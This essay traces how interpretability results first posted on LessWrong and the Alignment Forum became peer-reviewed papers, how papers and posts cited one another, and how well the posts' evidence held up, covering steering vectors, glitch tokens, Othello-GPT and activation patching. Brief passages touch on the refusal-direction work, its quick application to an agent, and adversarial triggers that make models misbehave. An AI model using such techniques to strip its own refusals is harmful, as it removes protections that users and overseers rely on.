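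| Result | Forum post | First preprint | Reviewed publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | August 2022 | January 2023 | ICLR, May 2023 |
| Othello | March 2023 | September 2023 | BlackboxNLP workshop, December 2023 |
| Refusal | April 2024 | June 2024 | ICML workshop, July 2024; NeurIPS, December 2024 |
| Glitch tokens | February 2023 | May 2024 (Land and Bartolo) | EMNLP, November 2024 |
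| Attribution patching | February 2023 | October 2023 (Syed and colleagues) | NeurIPS workshop, December 2023; BlackboxNLP workshop, November 2024 |
| Activation addition | May 2023 | August 2023 | None listed |

When authors expanded their own posts into papers, the papers reached their main venues seven to nine months after the posts. The glitch token paper, by other researchers, took 21 months. The original authors already had the code and data, while other researchers first had to find the post and decide it was worth their time. The attribution patching paper reached a workshop after only ten months, but one of its authors, Conmy, had commented on a draft of Nanda's post.

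### Authors who expanded their own posts

The central claims of the modular addition, Othello and refusal posts changed little when the posts became conference papers. The papers mainly added evidence from more networks, a proper benchmark or more chat models.

The papers also had more authors than the posts. The modular addition post had two authors, and the paper by Nanda and colleagues has five. Nanda wrote the Othello post alone and the paper with Lee and Wattenberg. Panickssery and Paleka, who had reviewed the refusal post, are co-authors of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Some of the improvement therefore came from new collaborators rather than conference reviewers. The refusal preprint of June 2024 already covered 13 models before the NeurIPS reviewers sent comments.

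In his later review of the modular addition post, Nanda discussed submitting to ICLR, which was his first serious experience of peer review. He wrote that the process made the writing, ideas and experiments "much better and clearer", but he gave most of the credit to Lawrence Chan, the paper's second author, who did almost all the work of adapting it to academic conventions. Nanda found those conventions tedious and was unsure whether publishing had been worth the effort.

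He regretted that some of the more interesting speculation, including much of the discussion of phase changes, had ended up in an appendix.

Nanda, a co-author, guessed that the ICLR paper accounted for less than half of the project's effect in drawing people into interpretability research, though he called the effect hard to measure. He thought that going viral on Twitter had done much more to make people aware of the work, and that the paper mainly made the result easier to cite and made it look more legitimate.

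### Two rejections from arXiv

Before the ICLR paper, Nanda tried to put the post on arXiv, the site where most machine-learning researchers share preprints. arXiv doesn't conduct peer review, but volunteer moderators decide whether a submission is suitable. Nanda first submitted a PDF printout of the web page, and the moderators rejected it, giving "Blog post" as the reason.

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, replied on the forum that the formatting was probably a large part of the problem. He said one arXiv moderator had apparently liked the content. Nanda had meanwhile paid someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, the typesetting system most researchers in the field use. arXiv rejected that version too, this time without explanation.

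So formatting alone can't explain both decisions, unless the second version still read too much like a blog post. ArXiv had also rejected another author's series of posts on brain-like AI, and that author wondered whether the cause was the layout, the casual tone or the unusual mix of subjects.

arXiv later accepted a substantially revised version of the modular addition work, and ICLR listed the paper in its top 25 per cent, which Nanda calls a spotlight. It would be wrong to conclude that the moderators had turned away a paper that expert reviewers then praised, because the ICLR reviewers read a different text with more experiments.

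The rejections also don't show that arXiv is closed to forum authors. In the same discussion, a mathematician with 28 papers on the site reported never having had a problem and usually needing less than 15 minutes to submit one. But first-time submitters may need an endorsement from an established author, and an academic email address can help them avoid this. Independent researchers, who wrote many of the forum posts, are less likely to have either.

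### The work of turning a post into a paper

Another forum author reported spending less than 20 hours writing a post about why people work on a theoretical branch of alignment, not counting the reading and thinking beforehand. Turning the post into a paper took more than five times as long. The author logged another 89 hours, and a co-author estimated 20 to 60 more of their own.

The co-author thought the additional text, figures and citations had improved the work, but the more scholarly style and the struggle with LaTeX margins had not. This paper was conceptual, whereas an interpretability paper may also need new experiments.

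A LessWrong developer nearly finished a tool for exporting posts as academic-looking PDFs, then shelved it. The tool would have saved some time, but Nanda's second rejection suggests it would not have been enough to get posts onto arXiv.

Authors have practical reasons to turn posts into papers. A former research consultant said in the discussion that the evidence summaries they had written for companies and governments almost never included work missing from Google Scholar and publication databases. A forum post could therefore be well known among alignment researchers and still be missed by people who search the literature systematically.

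### What other researchers kept and dropped

When researchers other than the original posters wrote the paper, they often changed the question. Land and Bartolo, for example, left out the model's insults and ominous remarks that the glitch-token post had reported, and kept only what they could measure automatically.

Nanda's attribution patching post already described a precise method, so the follow-up papers could test it more directly. Nanda co-authored the one with Kramár and colleagues, so that test was not fully independent.

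### Activation addition's changing claims

Turner's group announced its preprint on LessWrong as a full version of the steering post with "a few systematic tests". David Udell's forum post formed the basis of the paper, Gavin Leech joined as technical writer, and Monte MacDiarmid ran the additional experiments. The group also renamed the method from "algebraic value editing" to "activation addition", a name that implies less about why the method works.

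One of the new tests measured how much steering slows a model down. If $t_0$ is the time for an ordinary pass through the model and $t_1$ the time with steering, the extra cost is

$$\frac{t_1}{t_0} - 1.$$

This fraction shrank as the models got larger, which supports the claim that steering would still need little extra compute on bigger models. The tests of effectiveness were narrower. The success rate of more than 90 per cent at steering towards weddings came from a single prompt, with 200 completions for each layer.

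The preprint also added an appendix table to support the post's claim that steering works less well without the subtraction, a claim that a reader had questioned on the forum.

Turner and colleagues used the template of AAAI, a large AI conference, for an early version of the paper, which suggests that they planned to submit it there. By October 2024 they had changed the title from *Activation Addition* to *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* and were reporting results on newer models. They claimed state-of-the-art results in the abstract from that time, which MATS (formerly SERI-MATS) reproduces on its website. They withdrew that claim in a later text prepared for ICLR 2025, which is on Leech's website under the heading *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023).

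| Version | Main models | Compared with other methods | Effect on unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early preprint | GPT-2 | Less computation and effort than fine-tuning | Preserves performance |
| October 2024 abstract | Llama 3 and OPT, among others | State of the art at reducing toxicity and making negative text positive | Preserves performance |
| ICLR 2025 version | Llama 3.1 8B | Not state of the art | "Sometimes" preserves performance |

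In the ICLR version, Turner and colleagues say they changed the claim because other researchers had released stronger methods and because standardised tests on posts from /pol/ had shown that activation addition did not consistently do better across datasets. If stronger methods were the only reason, the claim could have been true when they first made it, but the test results mean that the original evidence was too narrow.

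The first reason doesn't fully explain the October abstract, because the strongest competitor in the later comparison, language model arithmetic, had already appeared at ICLR in May 2024. The authors could have compared activation addition with it before repeating the claim in October.

The early preprint put activation addition and inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li's group had developed independently, in separate categories because inference-time intervention used probes. The ICLR version puts them in the same category, which makes activation addition look less distinctive.

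ICLR's reviewers may have asked for some of these changes, but the authors don't mention reviewers in either of their two reasons. Leech's website lists the work as a preprint and links to the submission on OpenReview, where ICLR publishes its reviews.

Anyone who cites the preprint by its original year could be referring to a version that makes no claim about the state of the art, one that claims to reach it, or one that denies reaching it. The MATS page shows how an outdated claim can stay in circulation. Forum posts can also change after publication, but readers of the steering post could see objections in the comments below it. A preprint has no comment thread, so people who read only the October 2024 abstract would not learn that the authors later withdrew its main claim.

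### Workshops and training programmes

Many projects went through a workshop between the forum post and the full conference paper. Workshops usually accept shorter or less finished papers and review them more lightly. Acceptance at many workshops doesn't count as formal publication, so authors can get comments from specialists and still submit the work to a conference. Arditi's group presented the refusal work at an ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability in July 2024, five months before NeurIPS.

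*Steering Clear* (Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2024), a NeurIPS workshop paper on the limits of steering, found that steering vectors did worse as tasks became more complex, but usually did better than more flexible methods when there was little data. The experiments used a toy setup without a language model, which the authors acknowledged as a limitation.

*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao et al., 2025), an ICLR workshop paper, found that steering was reliable only on inputs similar to those used to create the vectors. Using more than about 80 examples brought little further benefit, whereas Panickssery's group had used hundreds. Steering also raised perplexity, though larger models degraded less.

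Training programmes also encouraged early posts because their schedules left little time for conference review. MATS runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley, and some participants continue in London for another six to 12 months. Conference review alone can take most of the first 12 weeks, so participants who want to show a result by the end of them need a faster way to publish. Arditi's group, which Nanda supervised in the programme, described its refusal post as a preview of a forthcoming paper. The early activation addition preprint also lists MATS as the affiliation of three authors.

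A preview lets readers find problems while the authors can still fix them. It also attracts attention before the full evidence is available. Someone applied the refusal technique to an agent two weeks after the post, about a month before the preprint appeared.

### Posts that never became papers

The famous cases are a poor guide to what usually happens to a forum post. Even among nine of the best-known results, the original authors helped write a peer-reviewed paper on only four: modular addition, sparse autoencoders, Othello and refusal.

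The proportion of ordinary posts that lead to papers could be far lower than the proportion of famous ones. A paper makes the original post better known, and researchers are more likely to write a paper about a well-known post. Suppose that 10 out of 200 interpretability posts lead to papers, and that eight of those 10 become famous, along with two of the other 190. Then 80 per cent of the famous posts have a paper, compared with 5 per cent of all posts.

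To work out the real figure, someone would have to list all the interpretability posts from these years and search for papers that followed each one. LessWrong's yearly totals can't be the starting point because they cover every subject on the site. Anyone counting carefully would also have to decide whether to include papers by people who didn't write the original post, as with glitch tokens.

The lack of a paper doesn't necessarily mean that the work failed. *Publish or perish*, a 2023 forum post, urged alignment researchers to make their work easier for academics to use. A commenter who had researched alignment full-time for two years said they had written no peer-reviewed papers about it and had no immediate plans to. They called the decision "not even a close call" and disputed the suggestion that almost everyone who avoided academic publishing was making a mistake. They did not work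 on the kind of experiments that machine-learning conferences publish, so their argument applies less well to interpretability.

Some results never become papers because they are negative or incomplete. If authors are more likely to write up their successes, methods will look more reliable in conference papers than in forum posts. Page limits also leave papers less room for failures, such as the unsuccessful search for a French vector described in the steering post.

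### Publishing interpretability in 2025 and 2026

Interpretability researchers now publish regularly at the main machine-learning conferences. Wu and colleagues published *AxBench* at ICML in 2025. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ICLR 2026, showed that simple tools can reveal what subject a model was fine-tuned on. Nanda is a co-author, and the paper lists MATS and Anthropic's fellowship programme as affiliations alongside universities in Switzerland, France and the United States. People in training programmes can therefore publish through the same channels as academics.

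Researchers can also publish in journals. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that change a model's internal representations. It appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which accepts submissions all year and makes its reviews public. The journal's reviewers judge mainly whether the evidence supports the claims, so a paper doesn't need to beat every competing method. Those criteria would suit a project like activation addition, whose authors came to present its drawbacks as well as its benefits.

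Company laboratories publish through several channels. At a NeurIPS workshop, Apple researchers presented *ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether the features found by steering methods are interpretable. Google DeepMind's team published its negative results on sparse autoencoders directly on the forum, while Kantamneni and colleagues posted a summary of a paper there. Researchers still use forum posts to report first results, but also to discuss finished papers.

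Conference review has meanwhile come under strain. In a retrospective on the 2026 conference, ICLR's organisers describe a large increase in scale and a malicious user who exploited OpenReview's API. They investigated reports of collusion, threats and harassment, and rejected the submissions of any ICLR participants they found responsible. They also changed how senior reviewers made recommendations, which put extra stress on those involved. The relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance nevertheless remained similar to that of earlier years.

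## How posts and academic papers cited each other

When a forum result is also published as a paper, many researchers who build on it cite the paper rather than the post, which makes the post's influence harder to see. Some forum authors learned of earlier academic research only from comments on their posts, and critics accused the community of renaming ideas that academics already had.

### Citations from papers to posts

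Citation practices vary, as the reference lists of four papers show. Earlier sections discussed three of them: Kramár and colleagues' tests of attribution patching, Land and Bartolo's search for under-trained tokens, and AxBench, Wu and colleagues' comparison of steering methods. The fourth is *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), for which Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained their own versions of Othello-GPT at Harvard.

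| Citing paper | Result | Version cited |
|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Attribution patching | Nanda's website |
| Kramár and colleagues | Logit lens | Alignment Forum post |
| Kramár and colleagues | Activation addition | Preprint |
| Kramár and colleagues | Sparse autoencoders | Preprint by Cunningham's group |
| Land and Bartolo | Glitch tokens | Two of the LessWrong posts |
| Hazineh and colleagues | Othello | Nanda's website |
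| Wu and colleagues | Maze network | Two Alignment Forum posts and the preprint |
| Wu and colleagues | Activation addition | Preprint |
| Wu and colleagues | Othello | Workshop paper |
| Wu and colleagues | Sparse autoencoders | ICLR paper |

The 2022 interim report on sparse autoencoders by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge is the post most affected by missing citations. Neither of the two papers that discuss the method cites it. The logit lens and glitch tokens had no paper by their original authors, so researchers cited the posts. Kramár and colleagues cite Nanda's website for attribution patching, but they can't have chosen it out of reluctance to cite a forum, because they also cite four works on the Alignment Forum.

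Citing a later version can also make a result look newer than it is. The post on steering GPT-2-XL appeared in May 2023, but Wu and colleagues date the work to 2024, the year of a revised preprint. In their history of steering, they list it among methods that interpretability researchers adopted "from late 2023".

Land and Bartolo cite the first and third glitch-token posts but not the second, which contained the copying test. They cite a 2021 academic paper by Daniel Biś and colleagues to explain why the output vectors of unused tokens end up pointing the same way. A forum commenter had made a similar argument about GPT-2's embeddings in 2023, apparently without knowing that academics had studied the effect.

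Hazineh and colleagues cite Nanda's Othello post but get its main result wrong. They write that it showed the potential for a linear encoding "albeit without an interpretable representation", and then present "mine" and "yours" as a new way to describe the board, although Nanda had already proposed this in the post. Hazineh and colleagues may have been misled because Nanda trained separate probes for Black's and White's turns, while they trained a single probe for both. Their probe reached 99.5 per cent accuracy for "mine" and "yours", compared with at most 75.8 per cent for disc colours. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg had published almost the same figures a month earlier in a preprint that Hazineh and colleagues don't cite.

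### Why citation counts are unreliable

MATS, the training programme behind the glitch-token research, lists 18 citations for the first post by Rumbelow and Watkins. The count is undated, so it is unclear how many of the citations came after May 2024, when researchers could cite Land and Bartolo instead.

Counts for a result with both a post and a paper are also difficult to combine. Suppose that 50 papers cite the post, 80 cite the later paper, and 20 of these cite both. Looking up only the post gives 50, and adding the two counts gives 130, but the correct number of citing papers is

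$$50 + 80 - 20 = 110.$$

Finding the overlap requires comparing the two lists of citing papers. Even a count of 110 would leave out researchers who learned of the result from the post and cited neither version.

Citation indexes work by matching each reference to a record of the cited work, often with the help of a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign. Forum posts usually have no DOI, and the four reference lists contain several other obstacles:

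- The same post can have separate addresses on the two forums and on the author's website.
- Land and Bartolo give no address for the glitch-token posts and simply label them "Blog Post".
- Wu and colleagues use shortened links for three forum posts, which will stop working if the link service closes.
- Kramár and colleagues date attribution patching to 2022, the year before the post.
- MATS lists Rumbelow under the surname Cooper, which doesn't match the name in other reference lists.

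An index may treat such variants as separate works or ignore them.

Saphra analysed the papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, more than three times as many of these papers referred to CVPR, a computer vision conference, as to any of the main language conferences. Machine-learning researchers therefore paid little attention to language research, and those who moved into interpretability could easily have missed it.

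The other count comes from Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who had co-written a survey of interpretability research. In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), a post in his 12-part forum series on interpretability, he reported that only four of the survey's 21 subsections on research drew significantly on work from the AI safety community. This measure is rough because it depends on how the survey's authors divided the field. Neither count traces citations between forum posts and papers, which would require searching the full text of papers for the posts' titles and every version of their addresses.

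### The dispute over task arithmetic

The argument under the GPT-2-XL steering post was about a paper that its authors already knew. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Editing models with task arithmetic*, presented at ICLR in 2023, had changed models by adding and subtracting vectors of weights. If $\theta_0$ stands for a model's original weights and $\theta_1$ for its weights after fine-tuning on some task, the edited model has the weights

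$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \lambda(\theta_1 - \theta_0).$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative $\lambda$ moves the model away from the task. For example, one could fine-tune a model on toxic text, then subtract the resulting weight change from the original model to make it less toxic. Activation addition has almost the same form, but adds a difference between activations and leaves the weights unchanged.

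Dan H objected that the post mentioned this earlier method in only one sentence of a footnote. He asked whether activation addition was really so novel and useful, or whether researchers not motivated by existential risk had already published a similar idea. Another commenter pointed out that the paper compared negative task vectors with fine-tuning for reducing toxicity. One of the post's authors replied that task vectors were differences between weights and that the approach was probably not very similar.

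Turner's group then added a paragraph to the related work section, calling task arithmetic a "dual" version of their method and noting that it requires fine-tuning. A reader found even this unclear and suggested stating outright that activation addition does not change the weights. A member of the group also pointed out that they had discussed the task arithmetic paper in their earlier post on the maze network. The dispute was therefore about how prominently to credit the paper and how closely to compare it with activation addition.

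Participants in the discussion also gave reasons to want both methods. One commenter argued that a deceptive ability might be inactive on most inputs, and so leave no trace in the activations, but still be visible in the weights. An author suggested an advantage of task vectors that the post had not mentioned: if training a model to be honest fails, one could train it to be dishonest and subtract the resulting change in weights. The author was also very unsure how useful activation addition would be, and thought task vectors would probably matter more if it allowed only superficial changes of style.

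### A 2019 precedent for generating prompts

Under the first glitch-token post, a commenter named Eric Wallace recommended *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019), whose first author has the same name. The paper describes a search for short, often meaningless phrases that make a model misbehave when added to its input. The commenter wrote that the paper "does the same thing" as the post, because both construct a prompt to produce a chosen output.

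A reader replied that the 2019 paper didn't seem to contain anything like " SolidGoldMagikarp" and asked whether the comparison applied to only one part of the post. The paper was a precedent only for the post's method of generating prompts, not for the glitch tokens. In another reply, someone thanked the commenter and said they hadn't known about the paper. Anyone who read the post without the comments could still miss the connection.

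### Reinvented methods and new names

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that such cases were common. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had published detailed analyses of neural networks since 2016 and had run the BlackboxNLP workshop since 2018, but many popular guides to mechanistic interpretability start their account of language models in 2021 or 2022. When forum researchers began to publish at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were repeating old work. One of the NLP researchers, Jacob Andreas, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

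Nanda's 2022 guide to the field credited activation patching to a paper from that year on editing facts in GPT models, but two other groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. In a later paper, Kramár, Nanda and colleagues cited both groups and traced the underlying idea to work on causal inference from 1992 and 2001. They also cited a 2021 paper that had used a formula similar to attribution patching to find important components in a network.

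Casper accused the AI safety community of having "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several lines of research. His longest example concerns superposition and polysemanticity. Machine-learning researchers had studied a closely related problem since 2012 under the name "entanglement", and by 2022 there was enough of this research for a survey. In 2016, another group had used both "polysemous" and "superposition" to describe word vectors with several meanings. Because the names differ, someone who searches for "superposition" may never find methods published under "disentanglement".

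Casper thought Chris Olah's group had known about entanglement but engaged with it too little in 2017 and 2020. He said a later Anthropic paper discussed it much better. He described his complaints about the name of one probing method as "nitpicks".

Many of the examples were not forum posts. Olah's group had published in *Distill*, an online journal, and the probing method came from a preprint. One of the strongest complaints came from Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, who said a 2023 preprint by Andy Zou and colleagues ignored about five years of research. Publishing outside the forums was evidently not enough to prevent neglect of earlier research. Casper put more weight on the community's close personal ties and on advice to new researchers to start projects instead of reading widely.

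### Replies to the criticism

Some readers of *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* agreed with the post and added examples. One thought that causal scrubbing, a method published on the Alignment Forum for testing explanations of a network, might duplicate academic research on causal abstraction. A post by Erik Jenner, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Egor Zverev compares the two approaches. Garriga-Alonso had helped develop causal scrubbing.

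Others thought Casper had overstated his case. He had argued that explaining a network's circuits is much like program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, which is known to be very hard. One reader said that describing this similarity as reinvention was "far too strong", and pointed out that solving toy problems has often led to theories that work on real ones. Casper agreed that this could happen but doubted the work would be especially useful for safety.

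Another reader defended reinvention as a normal and valuable part of research. The reader argued that groups often use different terms for the same subject, and that two people working on the same idea seldom do exactly the same thing. A convincing criticism, in the reader's view, would name a result that someone had claimed as new and the earlier paper that contained it. Casper replied that the different terms had confused him, and that disentanglement research had produced useful methods that the safety community had not.

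The cases here meet the reader's standard to different degrees. Activation patching comes closest, because the same technique had appeared two years before the paper Nanda credited. Task arithmetic doesn't meet it, because it changes a different part of the model. The work on adversarial triggers covers only part of the glitch-token post.

According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, supporters of mechanistic interpretability argued that their detailed explanations gave a deeper understanding of models than earlier methods had. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree in at least one case. Language researchers had described what individual attention heads do, but Anthropic's work on induction heads, which help a model continue repeated sequences, explained how pairs of heads work together.

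Academics overlooked useful work too. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many language researchers didn't know about the forum community, whose members may have taken the researchers' absence for lack of interest. Some members had also argued against academic publication because it might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Not publishing in academic venues would have made their results harder for academics to find.

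The two groups also tended to submit papers to different conferences. At a panel during BlackboxNLP 2023, Nanda acknowledged that interpretability researchers from the forums had mostly not engaged with specialised natural language processing venues. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which organises many of these venues, had preprint rules that discouraged some of the researchers, but it has since changed them. Saphra and Wiegreffe overstate the separation when they write that these researchers' efforts had not extended to such venues at all, since Nanda's Othello paper appeared at the same workshop and the steering paper by Panickssery's group won an award at ACL 2024.

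Wu and colleagues responded to the criticism by adding a short history of steering to their paper. In it, they credit a 2016 paper on image generation with first using a difference between averages to steer a model's output, and also cite the forum posts on the maze network.

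## What evidence the posts gave and what they left out

The forums had no rules about what evidence a post should contain, so authors decided how many models to test, what to compare their results with and whether to report failures. The table compares four of the best-known posts. The column on glitch tokens includes the follow-up post.

| | Modular addition | Glitch tokens | Othello | Steering GPT-2-XL |
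|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One network in full, several others less closely | GPT-3 models and ChatGPT, then GPT-2 and GPT-J | One | One |
| Size of test | All 12,769 possible inputs | All 50,257 tokens on one model | 100 games for the probe, a few positions for the edits | Sentences from GPT-4 essays, 300 restaurant reviews |
| Baseline | The network's ordinary loss | English words and nonsense strings | Li's published probe results | No steering, a random vector, one extra word in the prompt |
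| Negative results | A simple MLP used every frequency, not just a few | The guess about short vectors failed | Some edits needed another layer or more strength | No French vector, no conditional instructions |
| Choice of examples | None needed | Striking completions out of many thousands | The first few edits Nanda tried | Best of three, but best of 30 for the opening example |
| Shared code | Notebook with the analysis | Code for generating prompts | Notebook and code | Notebooks and code |
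| Stated confidence | High for the experiments, low for the explanation of grokking | List of tokens "not meant to be definitive" | High for the main results, with errors likely in details | High that steering works, low on how useful it is |

No post was strong on every point. Nanda and Lieberum could cover every input only because their network was so small. Rumbelow and Watkins tested the whole vocabulary but didn't publish their controls until a follow-up post the next day. Nanda's post on attribution patching compared the method with exact patching, an ideal baseline, but only on one small model and one task. The 2024 post on refusal covered ten models, so the format did not prevent broader tests.

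### Selection, failures and doubts

Turner's group gave an unusually exact account of how they chose their examples. They fixed the random seed and the settings for generating text, and usually showed the best of three completions. For the opening example, in which "I hate you because" continues with "you are so beautiful", they chose from 30 because they wanted a striking change without profanity. If steering produces an impressive completion one time in ten, the chance of getting at least one in $n$ attempts is

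$$1 - 0.9^n,$$

which is 27 per cent for three attempts and 96 per cent for 30. The opening example therefore shows that such a completion is possible, but not that it is typical.

The group also reported that, at layer 16, coefficients above 3 began to damage the model's predictions on unrelated text. Some of the post's examples used larger coefficients, and the group wrote that some of these had probably damaged the model too.

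They also included a result they could not explain. Turner had estimated a 75 per cent chance that steering would fail if they added only part of a vector. Steering still worked, and on one prompt the first 1,120 of the wedding vector's 1,600 entries produced more wedding words than the whole vector. They offered one hypothesis, which they called highly speculative.

Nanda began the Othello post by stating how many hours the work had taken and warning of likely errors, and described the research process, including confusing intermediate results, in a separate post. The post on modular addition gave different levels of confidence for different sections. Nanda was confident in the experiments but wrote that the explanation of grokking "could easily be totally wrong".

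Readers could see from these statements which claims needed more work, but readers can easily ignore a stated doubt, as happened with the doubt about the feature count in the sparse autoencoder report.

Readers could run shared notebooks, which made them more useful than the doubts stated in the posts. The steering notebook for GPT-2-XL needed a paid Google Colab account, but a version for the smallest GPT-2 did not. But running a notebook repeats the original test, so it does not supply a baseline or a second model that the post left out.

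### Missing error bars and comparisons

One steering experiment added a wedding vector at the front, middle or back of a prompt and counted the wedding words in 100 completions for each position. The averages were 0.70, 0.81 and 0.87 wedding words per completion, and the post concluded that later positions have a stronger effect. It gave no error bars, so readers can't tell from the averages alone whether the differences are due to chance.

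A rough estimate is possible. If wedding words occurred independently of one another, the standard error of the difference between front and back would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 + 0.87}{100}} \approx 0.125.$$

The observed difference of 0.17 is only 1.4 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because a text that mentions one wedding word is likely to mention others. The authors did say they wanted to repeat the test with more prompts and completions.

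The same post did not compare steering with sensible prompts or fine-tuning, which usually did better in later tests. It reported results for only one language model, although a colleague had run tests on GPT-J and a team member had experimented with Vicuna 13B. The post mentioned both in its acknowledgements and contributions but left out the results, so readers could not tell whether those results agreed with its own.

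### Causal tracing: a peer-reviewed comparison

If informal publishing caused these gaps, peer-reviewed work from the same period should have fewer of them. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) is a good test. It used a form of activation patching called causal tracing to study where a language model stores facts. Causal tracing needs no second prompt. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", the corrupted run uses the same words with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer answers "Seattle". The researchers then restored the original activations at one place at a time and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

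Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2-XL, the recovery was strong in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring MLP outputs there raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers store facts. They then built ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such layer to replace a fact with a false one.

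The paper had nearly everything the posts lacked. It compared ROME with several other editing methods on two models, using 7,500 test cases for GPT-2-XL and 2,000 for GPT-J, and gave 95 per cent confidence intervals. ROME scored 89.2 on GPT-2-XL, against 66.9 for the next best method, on a combined measure of whether a method made the edit, carried it over to paraphrases and left similar subjects alone. Fifteen volunteers also judged the edited models' text. The researchers shared their code, their dataset of 21,919 records and a notebook.

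"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME at different layers and tokens. ROME generalised best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. The paper took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this inference one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and measured how much of the lost probability each layer restored:

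$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

In one of their examples, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring a group of layers raised it to 0.47, the tracing effect would be about 0.51. They then edited the same fact at the same layer and measured how well the edit worked.

The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. It should be positive if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range edited by ROME and its successor, yet edits within that range still worked.

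Meng and colleagues compared averages, so they missed that the layer where tracing places a fact doesn't predict how easy the fact is to edit at a given layer. Tracing effects and edit success can both be highest in the middle layers on average, even if a fact that tracing places in layer 17 is just as easy to edit at layer 6 as any other fact.

One weakness of the new result is that ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and reinforcing it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2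 percentage points.

They thought causal tracing does show where information about a fact is present as the model runs, but that where an edit will work is a separate question. Tracing had also helped to identify the last token of the subject as a good place to edit. The mistake was to treat successful editing as confirmation of where the facts are stored.

Baselines, confidence intervals and peer review did not prevent that mistake. The ICLR paper on Othello also drew a conclusion that did not follow from its measurements. These two cases cannot show how common such errors are in reviewed papers, and both are well known partly because someone corrected them.

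Researchers can also take time to change their methods after a correction. *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, a 2024 study of how editing facts damages a model, still used causal tracing to choose which layer of a two-layer network to edit, according to its appendix.

### Rules for activation patching

The choice of noise also affected where causal tracing found facts. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replaced the noise with a different subject, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", in 145 pairs of prompts on GPT-2-XL. Restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time produced a clear peak in the effect around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers were restored.

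Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model's normal operation as well as removing the fact. On the task with John and Mary, the heads that copy the answer normally put 58 per cent of their attention on the correct name. When the names were swapped, the heads attended to the other name instead, as they should. With noise, they put 26 per cent on one name and 21 per cent on the other. But Zhang and Nanda did not call the original peak an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper result.

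The choice of measure can also hide an important component. Earlier research had found two heads in the smallest GPT-2 that push the model away from the correct name. In the corrupted run, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. To count as important, a harmful head had to lower it by about 0.027. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022 and so was not detected. When the researchers instead measured the difference between the two names' logits, which has no lower limit, they found both heads.

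At ICLR in 2024, Zhang and Nanda presented what they described as the first systematic study of activation patching. They recommended swapping tokens instead of adding noise, measuring logit differences, and patching single layers before groups of layers.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give practical advice from their experience. They stress that patching finds only what differs between two prompts. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and a similar prompt about the Louvre locates information about the landmark. Patching between the original prompt and its Italian translation locates information about the language, and may miss the recall of the fact completely. They advise researchers to use closely matched prompts when exploring, but to vary everything the proposed mechanism depends on when confirming it.

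They also note a flaw in the logit difference, the measure they trust most. Suppose that "Mary" leads "John" by 4 in the original run, and that their logits in the corrupted run are 10 and 14. If a patch damages the model and lowers both logits to 5, the difference moves from −4 to 0, as if the patch had restored half of the correct behaviour. They therefore recommend checking the individual logits and using several measures.

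### Informal publishing or a young field

Another possible explanation for the gaps is that the whole field was young. Zhang and Nanda found "little consensus" on how to do activation patching, and wrote that the method of corrupting prompts and the measure used tended to vary from paper to paper. This was equally true of peer-reviewed papers and posts. A conference reviewer in 2022 had no agreed standard for judging Meng's choice of noise.

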